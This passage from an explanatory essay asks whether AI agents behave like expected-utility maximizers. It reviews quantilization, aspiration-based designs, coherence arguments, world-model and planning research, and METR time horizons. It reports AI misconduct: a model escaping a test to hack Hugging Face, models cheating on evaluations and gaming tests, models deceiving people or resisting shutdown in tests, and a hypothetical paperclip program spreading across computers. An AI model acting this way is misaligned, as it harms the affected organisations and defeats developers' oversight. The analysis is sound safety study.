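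The proof also assumes that plans have no hidden benefits (negative harms). Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when these benefits have no limit. He divided the value of a plan into a part that the designer writes down, such as the stamp count, and a hidden part. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden part can be very bad but can't be very good. If it can be very good but only moderately bad, either imitating the person or maximizing gives a better guarantee. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

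Large benefits are a problem because they can cancel out large harms in an average. Suppose half of a person's plans benefit the neighbors by $1,000 and the other half cost them $1,000, so the average harm is zero. If the harmful half brings in more stamps, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from that half, and the neighbors lose $1,000 every time, even though twice the average harm is still zero.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. One was a video pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the aim was to travel without falling over. He trained some agents to imitate human demonstrations, some to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations, and some to maximize the flawed score by reinforcement learning, which is learning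 by trial and error from rewards.

The maximizers exploited the flaw in all three tasks and scored badly on the true measure. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitators on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators on pinball and on a driving task. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. Carey noted that the agents had learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer, so their performance could fall short of theoretical guarantees.

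*When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why the random choice is necessary. A machine could instead maximize stamps minus a penalty for unusual plans, but it would usually settle on one plan and use it every time. In the table, it might always send the letters, which the person sends only 4% of the time. Any hidden harm in the letters would then become 25 times as common, while a 0.1-quantilizer could make it at most 10 times as common.

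Carey considered quantilization one of the best ideas in AI safety, but doubted that its assumptions hold for a fully general, autonomous machine. Such a machine's actions could have enormously good or bad effects, and in that setting only imitation has a guarantee. LessWrong's page on *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, likewise treats it more as a theoretical tool than a practical design.

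### Aiming for a target since 2024

Quantilizers still need a utility function to rank plans. In April 2024, Jobst Heitzig, Simon Fischer and colleagues began a series of posts on *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, which are meant to work without one. They doubted that any objective function could adequately make a powerful AI behave morally, and thought that too few researchers were looking for designs that don't maximize anything.

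An aspiration is a target level that the agent tries to reach, such as an expected 100 stamps. Many plans may reach it, and the agent can use separate safety criteria to choose among them, for instance by picking the plan that disturbs other people least. Since the agent gets no credit for a 101st stamp or for a little more certainty, the safety criteria don't have to outweigh any gain in stamps. In the capped maximizer, a penalty for side effects has to be large enough to outweigh the gain every time.

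The target alone provides little protection, because the machine could still meet it on average by choosing at random between a takeover and doing nothing. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the other criteria, whose designer must still decide which changes to the world matter. A target can also be too high. If the collector asks for a trillion stamps, people may well try to stop the machine long before it gets there, even though it wouldn't try to collect more than that.

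The idea of enough is also useful when nobody chose the machine's goal. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that when AI systems end up with preferences their developers didn't intend, developers satisfy the ones that take few resources to satisfy. It compares these preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger is compatible with being a good person when food is easy to get. On this view, the danger is that developers create a situation where an AI can best get what it wants by escaping their control.

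Suppose training has left an AI that wants more stamps only until it has 100. If its developers reliably give it 100 stamps, it has almost nothing to gain from escaping. If it expects them to keep a promise of 100 stamps only half the time, an escape with a 60% chance of getting 100 stamps looks better. And if it always wants more stamps, the developers can make cooperation more attractive than escape only while they can offer more stamps than it expects to get by escaping.

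## 2022–2026: arguments over whether language models are maximizers

All these repairs change a machine's utility function or the rule for using it. Language models don't come with a utility function that a designer could cap or add a penalty to. Researchers still disagree about whether they behave like maximizers, or will start to with further training.

### How developers make a language model

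Developers usually train a language model in three stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. For each position in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the actual next token more likely. The error for each token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token after "the collector licked the" is "stamp" and the model gives it a 20% chance, the error is about 1.61. Raising the chance to 50% lowers the error to about 0.69. Better predictions lower the error regardless of whether the text describes anyone getting a stamp.

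In the second stage, the model learns to follow instructions. Developers train it on examples of good replies, and people compare the replies it then produces. A separate network learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, so the training maximizes:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

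KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the penalty on that difference. In theory, the best solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5, no reply can become more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as before. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance therefore stays below one in 100,000. A quantilizer has a similar limit, and both limits disappear in the same way when designers optimize harder. With β at 0.05, the maximum factor is about 485 million.

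The third stage uses tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Each stage of training raises or lowers a number, but the finished model doesn't need to calculate that number to write a reply. Its weights may contain something that works like a goal, but nobody wrote that goal down the way Hay wrote "stamps" into his device's third step. A user can ask for as many stamps as possible, but the request is only more text, and the model's response depends on its training.

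Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives a partly invented example of how much each stage of training contributes. A model with random weights might produce a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and training on checkable tasks to 30%. Byrnes attributes about 99% of a current model's competence to imitating people. In his example, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in improvement, which is closer to 95% but still supports his point. The later stages mostly select among behaviors the model already learned from text. That selection still matters to users, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 0.1% of the time.

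### Whether competence implies a goal

Some arguments about maximizers don't depend on the details of how an AI is trained. Suppose a collector will pay a penny to swap a red stamp for a blue one, another to swap the blue for a green, and a third to swap the green for the original red. After three trades, the collector has the same stamp and three fewer pennies. Coherence arguments rely on examples like this to show that an agent wastes what it values unless it acts like an expected-utility maximizer. A superintelligence would presumably notice and stop such waste, so we should expect it to look like a maximizer.

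Rohin Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this conclusion is almost empty. For any agent, one can write a utility function that gives it 1 point whenever it does what it would have done anyway and 0 points otherwise. A robot that only twitches would score 10 out of 10 for ten twitches, so it maximizes that function perfectly, yet it makes no attempt to gather resources or prevent a shutdown.

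The trick works because the function refers to the robot's own actions and not only to their results. Hay's device counts stamps in the final state of the world, so its actions score points only through the stamps they produce. Shah agrees that an agent with an explicit utility function will usually pursue goals, but he objects to inferring goals from intelligence alone. He leaves open whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

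*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic but argues that he missed an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) treats coherence as a pressure on agents, which is a weaker claim than a proof about how they behave. Training is the most convincing source of this pressure. If developers reward results, a system that spends resources on three swaps and ends up with what it had at the start will do badly, and training will change it.

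Shah's construction is mathematics, so no observation could refute it, but the claim about pressure can be tested. It would look wrong if models trained heavily on results became more capable without becoming more consistent in what they pursued.

### A text predictor asked for paperclips

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) tells a story about a model that seems to lack everything that makes Hay's device dangerous. Its builder has trained an excellent text predictor and has several reasons to think it is safe. The model has no wants, no memory between uses, and no idea of itself as a particular machine. One pass through its network does the work of perhaps ten seconds of human thought. The model also doesn't know the many details about people and factories that a disastrous plan would have to get right.

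The builder asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it replies with a short program that works as follows:

1. The program prepares an introduction for every request, explaining that the request is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow and that the script can call the model.
2. It asks the model for a list of ideas.
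3. For each idea, it asks the model again, in a separate run, for code that would carry the idea out.
4. It runs that code.

The model has invented the command for calling itself, since it can't know how anyone runs it. The program as printed also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the later requests would leave the idea out. The builder reads the program, understands it and decides not to run it.

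Veedrac then imagines what would have happened otherwise. The program might have crashed or placed a dozen orders. But one run of the model might output that the attempts are badly coordinated and suggest telling later runs how much time is left. The next run has to rebuild the program that called it to do this, and the rebuilt version lets further runs suggest improvements to the whole system. The programs spread through the local computers using an access command found in the builder's command history. One branch starts storing its results in a database, works much better than the others and shuts them down. By then a "civilization of programs" is pursuing paperclips, although the model itself never had that goal.

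The "tiger" of the title is optimality, by which Veedrac means being very good at finding answers that work. Agents are its "teeth" because building one is often the most effective method. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, since it can recommend calling a different model. If the builder asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, good enough advice might include building self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if someone sent them the wrong instructions.

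The story shows that a system can pursue a goal that isn't in the model, because the program sends the word "paperclips" in the introduction to every request. But the original program is far from a maximizer. It tries every idea on the list without counting paperclips or comparing ideas, and some later run has to add both abilities.

The story also assumes that the model would suggest such a program. A text predictor should answer roughly as a helpful person would, and few people respond to a shortage of paperclips by proposing a program that writes and runs other programs. Veedrac partly concedes this, because training did not reward answers so much better than the training text, and calls it "pure coincidence" that building a self-improving agent is such a good answer.

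After that, the builder has to run the code, the code has to work, and the model has to keep looking for paperclips after the first orders have gone through. Veedrac answers doubts about reliability by saying that only one branch needs to survive. If each of a thousand branches had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of organizing itself, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. But all the branches use the same model, so if it tends to stop once it has placed an order, they may all stop.

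Two of these assumptions have since become ordinary practice. Developers now let language-model agents run their own commands, and the programmer Simon Willison warns that an agent with access to a computer's command line can do anything its user could do there. Copies of one model can also do a great deal of work together. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini at Anthropic, describes giving 16 copies of the company's Claude model a shared programming project without active human intervention. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel. These copies had a definite task, however, and Veedrac's story depends on copies that keep expanding their task without being asked.

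Veedrac's view would lose much of its support if far more capable models kept using ordinary methods and stopped when their users had enough, even when run in loops like these with open-ended requests.

### Imitation and mixed motives

Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that language models are quite unlike the machines in the classic arguments, because a model that learns to reason by imitating people will probably pick up roughly human goals too. Under the classic arguments, AIs should become more like maximizers as they reason better, but Salib and Goldstein write that language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind".

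Salib and Goldstein apply this to a version of Bostrom's story in which the machine must make exactly one million paperclips and turns the solar system into equipment for checking its count. This capped maximizer keeps checking because it can never be completely certain that the count is right. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 counting so neurotically. Neither model was out when their essay appeared on 21 May 2025, so this was an expectation. A model that kept recounting or buying long after it had completed an ordinary request would be evidence against it, especially if more capable models did so more often.

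The essay also casts doubt on the self-improvement in stories like Veedrac's. Salib argued in 2024 that an AI has no guarantee that a more powerful successor would share its goals, so building one is risky for the AI too. Suppose a stamp-collecting AI expects to collect a million stamps if it doesn't build a successor. A successor would collect ten million if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. The AI should build the successor only if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. The risk can therefore delay self-improvement, but a large enough gain would still justify it.

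Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a related objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He criticizes people who treat a general argument about incentives as proof that AI will destroy humanity. He thinks the argument assumes, without saying so, that a model pursues "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and chooses actions only for their results. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically far more complex. Amodei still thinks AI is dangerous, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, quotes his warning that it will "test who we are as a species". Amodei thinks a model might instead become dangerous by developing a paranoid or violent personality, or by deciding that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat every other player.

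Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* calls Dario Amodei's essay good in many respects but also criticizes it. *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira's conversation with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, includes the complaint that "inevitability" is a strawman. This seems fair, because a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would be alarming enough without proof that it was certain.

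Other critics argue that the thought experiment doesn't need to assume a single goal, because a powerful maximizer with many goals can end up acting as if it had one. Suppose it has a million units of resources and values a hundred things, one of which is stamps. It gains nothing by spending more than 100 units on any of the other ninety-nine, but it always values more stamps. The machine spends 9,900 units on the ninety-nine and the remaining 990,100, about 99%, on stamps. Having many motives is therefore no protection in itself. But the example assumes a maximizer, and Amodei doubts that language models are maximizers. The content of the other motives also matters. If one of them is a refusal to harm people, and the machine never trades it for stamps, it can spend 99% of its resources on stamps without harming anyone.

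An alternative to a maximizer might be a coding agent that understands that controlling more computers would slightly raise its chance of finishing a program, but still just writes the program because training has shaped it to do what programmers do. Critics reply that such systems will lose to competitors that pursue results more single-mindedly. This is a prediction about which systems people will build and use, so it could be right even if Amodei is right about Claude.

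Some critics add that today's models behave well only because they aren't yet powerful enough to do otherwise. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offer vague theory and parables instead of evidence. The same complaint applies to these critics unless they say how powerful a model must be before its good behavior counts as evidence against their view. If a system ran a large company for years against strong competitors, and still accepted correction and took no more power than its owners gave it, that should count. Amodei's view would be seriously weakened if a model's many personalities served one objective across unrelated tasks.

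### What reinforcement learning changes

Salib and Goldstein caution that their conclusion may not hold for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. These begin as ordinary language models, but reinforcement learning then trains them to produce long chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, was trained in a similar way and won with strategies people sometimes found incomprehensible. Goals that a model learned by imitation might drift as training selects for success.

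Byrnes explains why imitation matters. In pretraining, a model that sees the letter "a" come next learns to produce an "a" in the same place. People learn from others less directly. If you see a man queue for ice cream, you learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but you join the queue only if you want some or want to fit in. An AI that learned everything from rewards would learn facts about people in this way, without picking up their concern for each other.

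Byrnes expects brain-like AGI, his term for a future kind of AI, to learn like this. He thinks it will treat people as something to manipulate unless someone invents a better reward function. Programmers would write the reward function in code, and the AI could exploit loopholes in it, as the Tetris program did when it paused the game forever to avoid losing. But Byrnes doesn't think such an AI must resemble Hay's device, because it could have preferences about how it acts as well as about the results.

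He is less worried about language models, since kindness in human writing usually doesn't hide a plot. But he thinks reinforcement learning is making them worse. Suppose 60% of a model's behavior after pretraining is reliably kind, 5% is kind only until betrayal pays, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings can remove the 35%, but it can't separate the other two, which look the same to raters. Their shares rise to about 92% and 8%, still a ratio of 12 to 1. If training on checkable tasks then doubles the weight of the treacherous behavior, because it succeeds more often, the ratio falls to 6 to 1.

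These numbers are invented, and the last step is the most doubtful. Byrnes points to users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He also mentions flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating, which developers can presumably fix. A model that cheats on a programming test isn't necessarily waiting for a chance to betray its owner. If developers greatly increased this kind of training and their models became more honest, his account of language models would look wrong. His forecast about brain-like AGI is harder to test because nobody has built it. Evidence against it would be a capable agent that learned only from simple rewards, without imitating people, and was kind even when it could gain by cruelty.

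Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) argues that paperclip-style goals have already returned. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the test. On this view, training models to predict text only postponed the problem, because training them on tasks gives them the goal of succeeding at those tasks.

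The Hugging Face incident partly resembles the stamp story. Nobody had listed every method the system shouldn't use, and it found one that its developers hadn't intended. But a test has a highest possible score, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the system went back to its exam once it had what it was looking for. It seems to have searched very widely for ways to reach a limited goal, and it showed no sign of seeking ever more of anything.

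### Refusing dangerous options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, argued in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that a model can have strange motives and still be safe. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect current methods to produce AI systems with a tangle of inhuman drives. Carlsmith finds this plausible, and he accepts that a powerful system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would create a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers should aim for the easier goal of building AI that follows instructions and rejects dangerous options.

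In the earlier example, an AI can send letters that bring in 170,000 stamps or release a virus that brings in two million. A maximizer that loses 1,000 stamps' worth of utility for breaking into computers still releases the virus. An agent that rejects any plan involving a break-in sends the letters, however many stamps the virus would yield. It would do so even if its reasons for liking stamps were thoroughly alien. Carlsmith compares such an agent to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

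In his framework, an AI's decision to turn against people depends on four things: how satisfied it is with the best safe option, how averse it is to the dangerous methods, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. Hay's device isn't averse to any method, but an aversion to enough of the dangerous ones could make it much safer without changing its goal.

An agent that refuses to write a virus might still pay somebody else to write one. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and adds that strange motives make it harder to predict how an agent's refusals will carry over to new situations. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in systems smarter than people, but is more hopeful about less capable systems that could help with safety research.

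Carlsmith also asks people who learn from AI's bad behavior to learn from its good behavior too. When he wrote, models had deceived people and resisted shutdown in some tests, but mostly for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had turned against people to pursue a strange long-term goal. Such a case would support Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of alien goals. Repeated failures to refuse, above all when a dangerous option was really available, would be stronger evidence against Carlsmith's own proposal. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, though OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model's refusals before the test.

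## 2023–2026: what language models know about the world and how they plan

Hay's device starts with a correct model of the universe and compares every plan before it acts, whereas a language model has to learn how the world responds to actions and come up with plans before it can compare them. A system that is bad at both can't make much progress toward any goal.

Predicting text doesn't obviously require knowledge of the world or the ability to plan. A model trained on a million descriptions of auctions could plausibly continue another one without being able to predict what would happen if it placed a bid itself.

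### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned what its actions lead to.

Their proof concerns a world with a finite number of states, in which each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to another. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as ordering a stamp, mounting it and ordering another, or a choice between two such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

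Anyone who knows how such an agent chooses can then work out a model of its world. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Suppose a dealer delivers 70% of orders. The agent will place 100 orders, but it must first press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to getting more than k deliveries, and the right one to getting k or fewer. A competent agent presses left when k is 50 and right when k is 90. If we try every k, the agent switches from left to right at about 70, so we can infer the dealer's delivery rate without looking inside the agent.

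For goals with n = 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the error on a delivery rate of 95% is at most about 3 percentage points. For an event with a 1% chance, the maximum error is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the chance itself. An agent could therefore meet this standard without knowing whether a 1% gamble on 10¹⁵ stamps had any chance of success. The agent would have to handle goals with about 22,000 steps to reduce that error to 0.1 points. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents can perform adequately without learning rare transitions, but a plan to fill the world with stamps would depend on events that are rare or have never happened.

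They also proved that the result fails for agents whose goals must all be reached on the next move. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

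This result is stronger than the coherence arguments because the goals are set independently of what the agent does, so the agent can fail at them. Shah could write a utility function for a robot that only twitches by choosing the function to fit whatever the robot did.

But the assumptions don't fit the stamp story well. If the agent can get from any state to any other, nothing is irreversible, which rules out permanent shutdown and human extinction. An agent on the internet also sees only the messages it receives, not the whole state of the world. Finally, Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

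### A street map and a law of gravity

Researchers have also looked for world models in particular networks. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello represented the board internally. Later tests raised doubts about findings like this.

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The best network's turns were legal 99% of the time. The researchers then drew the street map that its routes implied. They added nonexistent streets only when a route couldn't be drawn without them, but the map still included streets with physically impossible orientations. When they forced the taxi off its preferred route three quarters of the time, the network's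 directions got much worse.

They concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same network and disagreed. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there from the network's internal activity. The network's representation of an intersection also indicated exactly which turns were legal there in 99.4% of cases.

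The network also used this map to choose turns. The researchers changed its internal record of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network responded in at least one ride by choosing the turn that would have led from that intersection to the destination.

The network was weak at tracking the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on a long ride, while the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can outweigh it. The network then picks a turn that would be legal there but not where the taxi is. Such situations made up only 0.1% of those in training, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the correct signal prevented many of the illegal turns.

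The theorem doesn't cover this failure, because its agent always sees where it is. A stamp-collecting agent would be more like the taxi, because over several months it would have to infer from incomplete replies which dealers had posted their stamps and which accounts the bank had frozen. It could know how banks work and still act on a wrong belief about its own account.

A second test was less encouraging. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues studied a network that predicted the orbits of planets accurately. They tested what it had learned by looking at how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. Its predictions of the forces on the planets didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that fitted them best made no physical sense. Such a network may correctly predict where a planet will be next year but be unable to predict where it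 would go if somebody pushed it.

The orbit network takes no actions and pursues no goals, so this result doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues. But it does affect how far we can trust a model that learned mostly by prediction. The device's search would make the problem worse, because the plans with the most extreme results tend to be very different from anything in the training data.

### Planning inside the network

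In March 2025, Anthropic published evidence that one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, plans ahead even though it writes one token at a time. The researchers gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model had an internal representation of the word "rabbit" by the break between the lines, before it had written any of the second one.

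To check that this affected the writing, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept in the network, and the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

One of the researchers gave a simpler example in a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. To answer "An astronomer" rather than "A astronomer", a model has to choose the second word before it writes the first. Training a model only to predict the next word therefore rewards some looking ahead.

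This is a limited kind of planning, in which the model picks a rhyming word and then writes a line that ends with it. Hay's device predicts what the world will be like after each possible message, and the rhyme experiment gives no evidence that the model does anything similar.

The taxi network reaches its destination with even less. Beckmann and colleagues found an internal signal, which they call a goal compass, that represents the direction of the destination and makes turns in that direction more likely. When they set the compass to another direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. Much of the network's navigation consists of favouring turns towards the destination at each corner, although from outside it might seem to be comparing routes.

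Newer models can solve much harder problems without a chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that models usually produce before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way on 37 sets of problems. Several of the sets require planning, such as the Tower of London puzzle, in which the solver rearranges balls on pegs to match a target.

| Problems solved without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
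|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The researchers estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is shaky because Astra did so well on the easier sets that the researchers added ten imaginary harder ones and assumed it would fail them all. Without those, the best estimate was two and a half hours, with a very large margin of error. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some of the imaginary problems.

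The improvement in the table doesn't depend on that assumption, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the network compares moves or recognizes a familiar pattern. One result suggests that it does some computation that doesn't appear in its output. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no hints, but they give the network more steps of computation before it has to answer.

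### Learning an unfamiliar game

Current agents do most of their planning in writing, where we can read it. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is useful here because it gives agents a world they haven't seen. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each control does, work out the aim and reach it.

When the test launched in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. People have solved all the test's games.

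ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that also scored below 1%. The most common failure was what it calls "true local effect, false world model". In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned that one control turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it to copy the target picture. In another, it passed the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character, but the mistake hurt it on the second level, which it never passed.

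By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup, which also carries over the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Much of its shortfall on the standard setup was therefore due to limited memory. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

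ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier Astra invented a shorthand for the state of each game and used it to write plans several moves long, such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. With OpenAI's setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

In a third setup, Astra could also run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it used four programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the movements of patrols and check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the device's procedure, in which a model predicts the result of each move and a search uses those predictions to choose one, but Astra had to build its model by playing.

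These games are much simpler than the world of stamp dealers. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite end. No other player responds to the agent's winning move by changing tactics, as banks and police would in the story.

### Tasks that take a person a week

The stamp-collecting device works for a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the usual measure of how long a task an agent can manage. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task the agent should have a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures.

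GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That success rate is an average across tasks. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

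The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But an error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. A tenfold increase also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

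When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often by exploiting flaws in the tests that its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

How models perform when no program can check the answer matters more for the stamp story. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

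*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with internal data from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Stamp collecting falls somewhere between these kinds of work. Anyone can count the stamps at the end, but along the way the agent has to judge whether a dealer is honest or a rumor is true. A year of it would also be hard for an agent that completed each week's work only half the time. If one failed week made the whole project fail, the chance of completing all 52 would be about one in 4.5 quadrillion. If the agent could notice each failure and try again, it would take about twice as long but probably finish. Its ability to recover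 from mistakes would therefore matter far more than its weekly success rate.

### The device and a current agent compared

| Part | Hay's device | Language-model agent, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Supplied complete | Learned from text and training tasks, then extended by trying things out |
| Accuracy | Correct everywhere | Good in familiar situations and small closed games, unreliable in rare ones |
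| Plans considered | Every possible sequence of packets | A few in writing, or many inside a search program |
| Horizon | One year, planned before the first packet | Software tasks of about a working week, half the time, with changes of plan on the way |
| Rule for choosing | Highest expected number of stamps | Tendencies that training has left in the network |

Language models are closing the gap with the stamp-collecting device in how accurately they predict and how far ahead they plan, and they are improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result. An agent doesn't have to match the device's model of the world to be effective, because it can adjust its plan to the replies it gets, while the device has to be right from the start.

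The stamp collector differs in kind from any real agent in the number of plans it compares, since no computer will ever compare sequences whose number has 114 billion digits. A real agent's choice depends on which plans it thinks of. If it draws 20 plans independently and carries out the best, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of coming up on each draw has at most a 20-in-a-million chance of being chosen, however many stamps it is expected to yield. This limit works like a quantilizer's and weakens in similar ways. An agent that draws a million plans will probably find the rare one, and further training can make that plan more likely to be drawn.

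Whether the model is learned or supplied is also a difference of kind, but it matters less to the story. An accurate learned model of how viruses spread would be as useful to the stamp-collecting AI as a supplied one.

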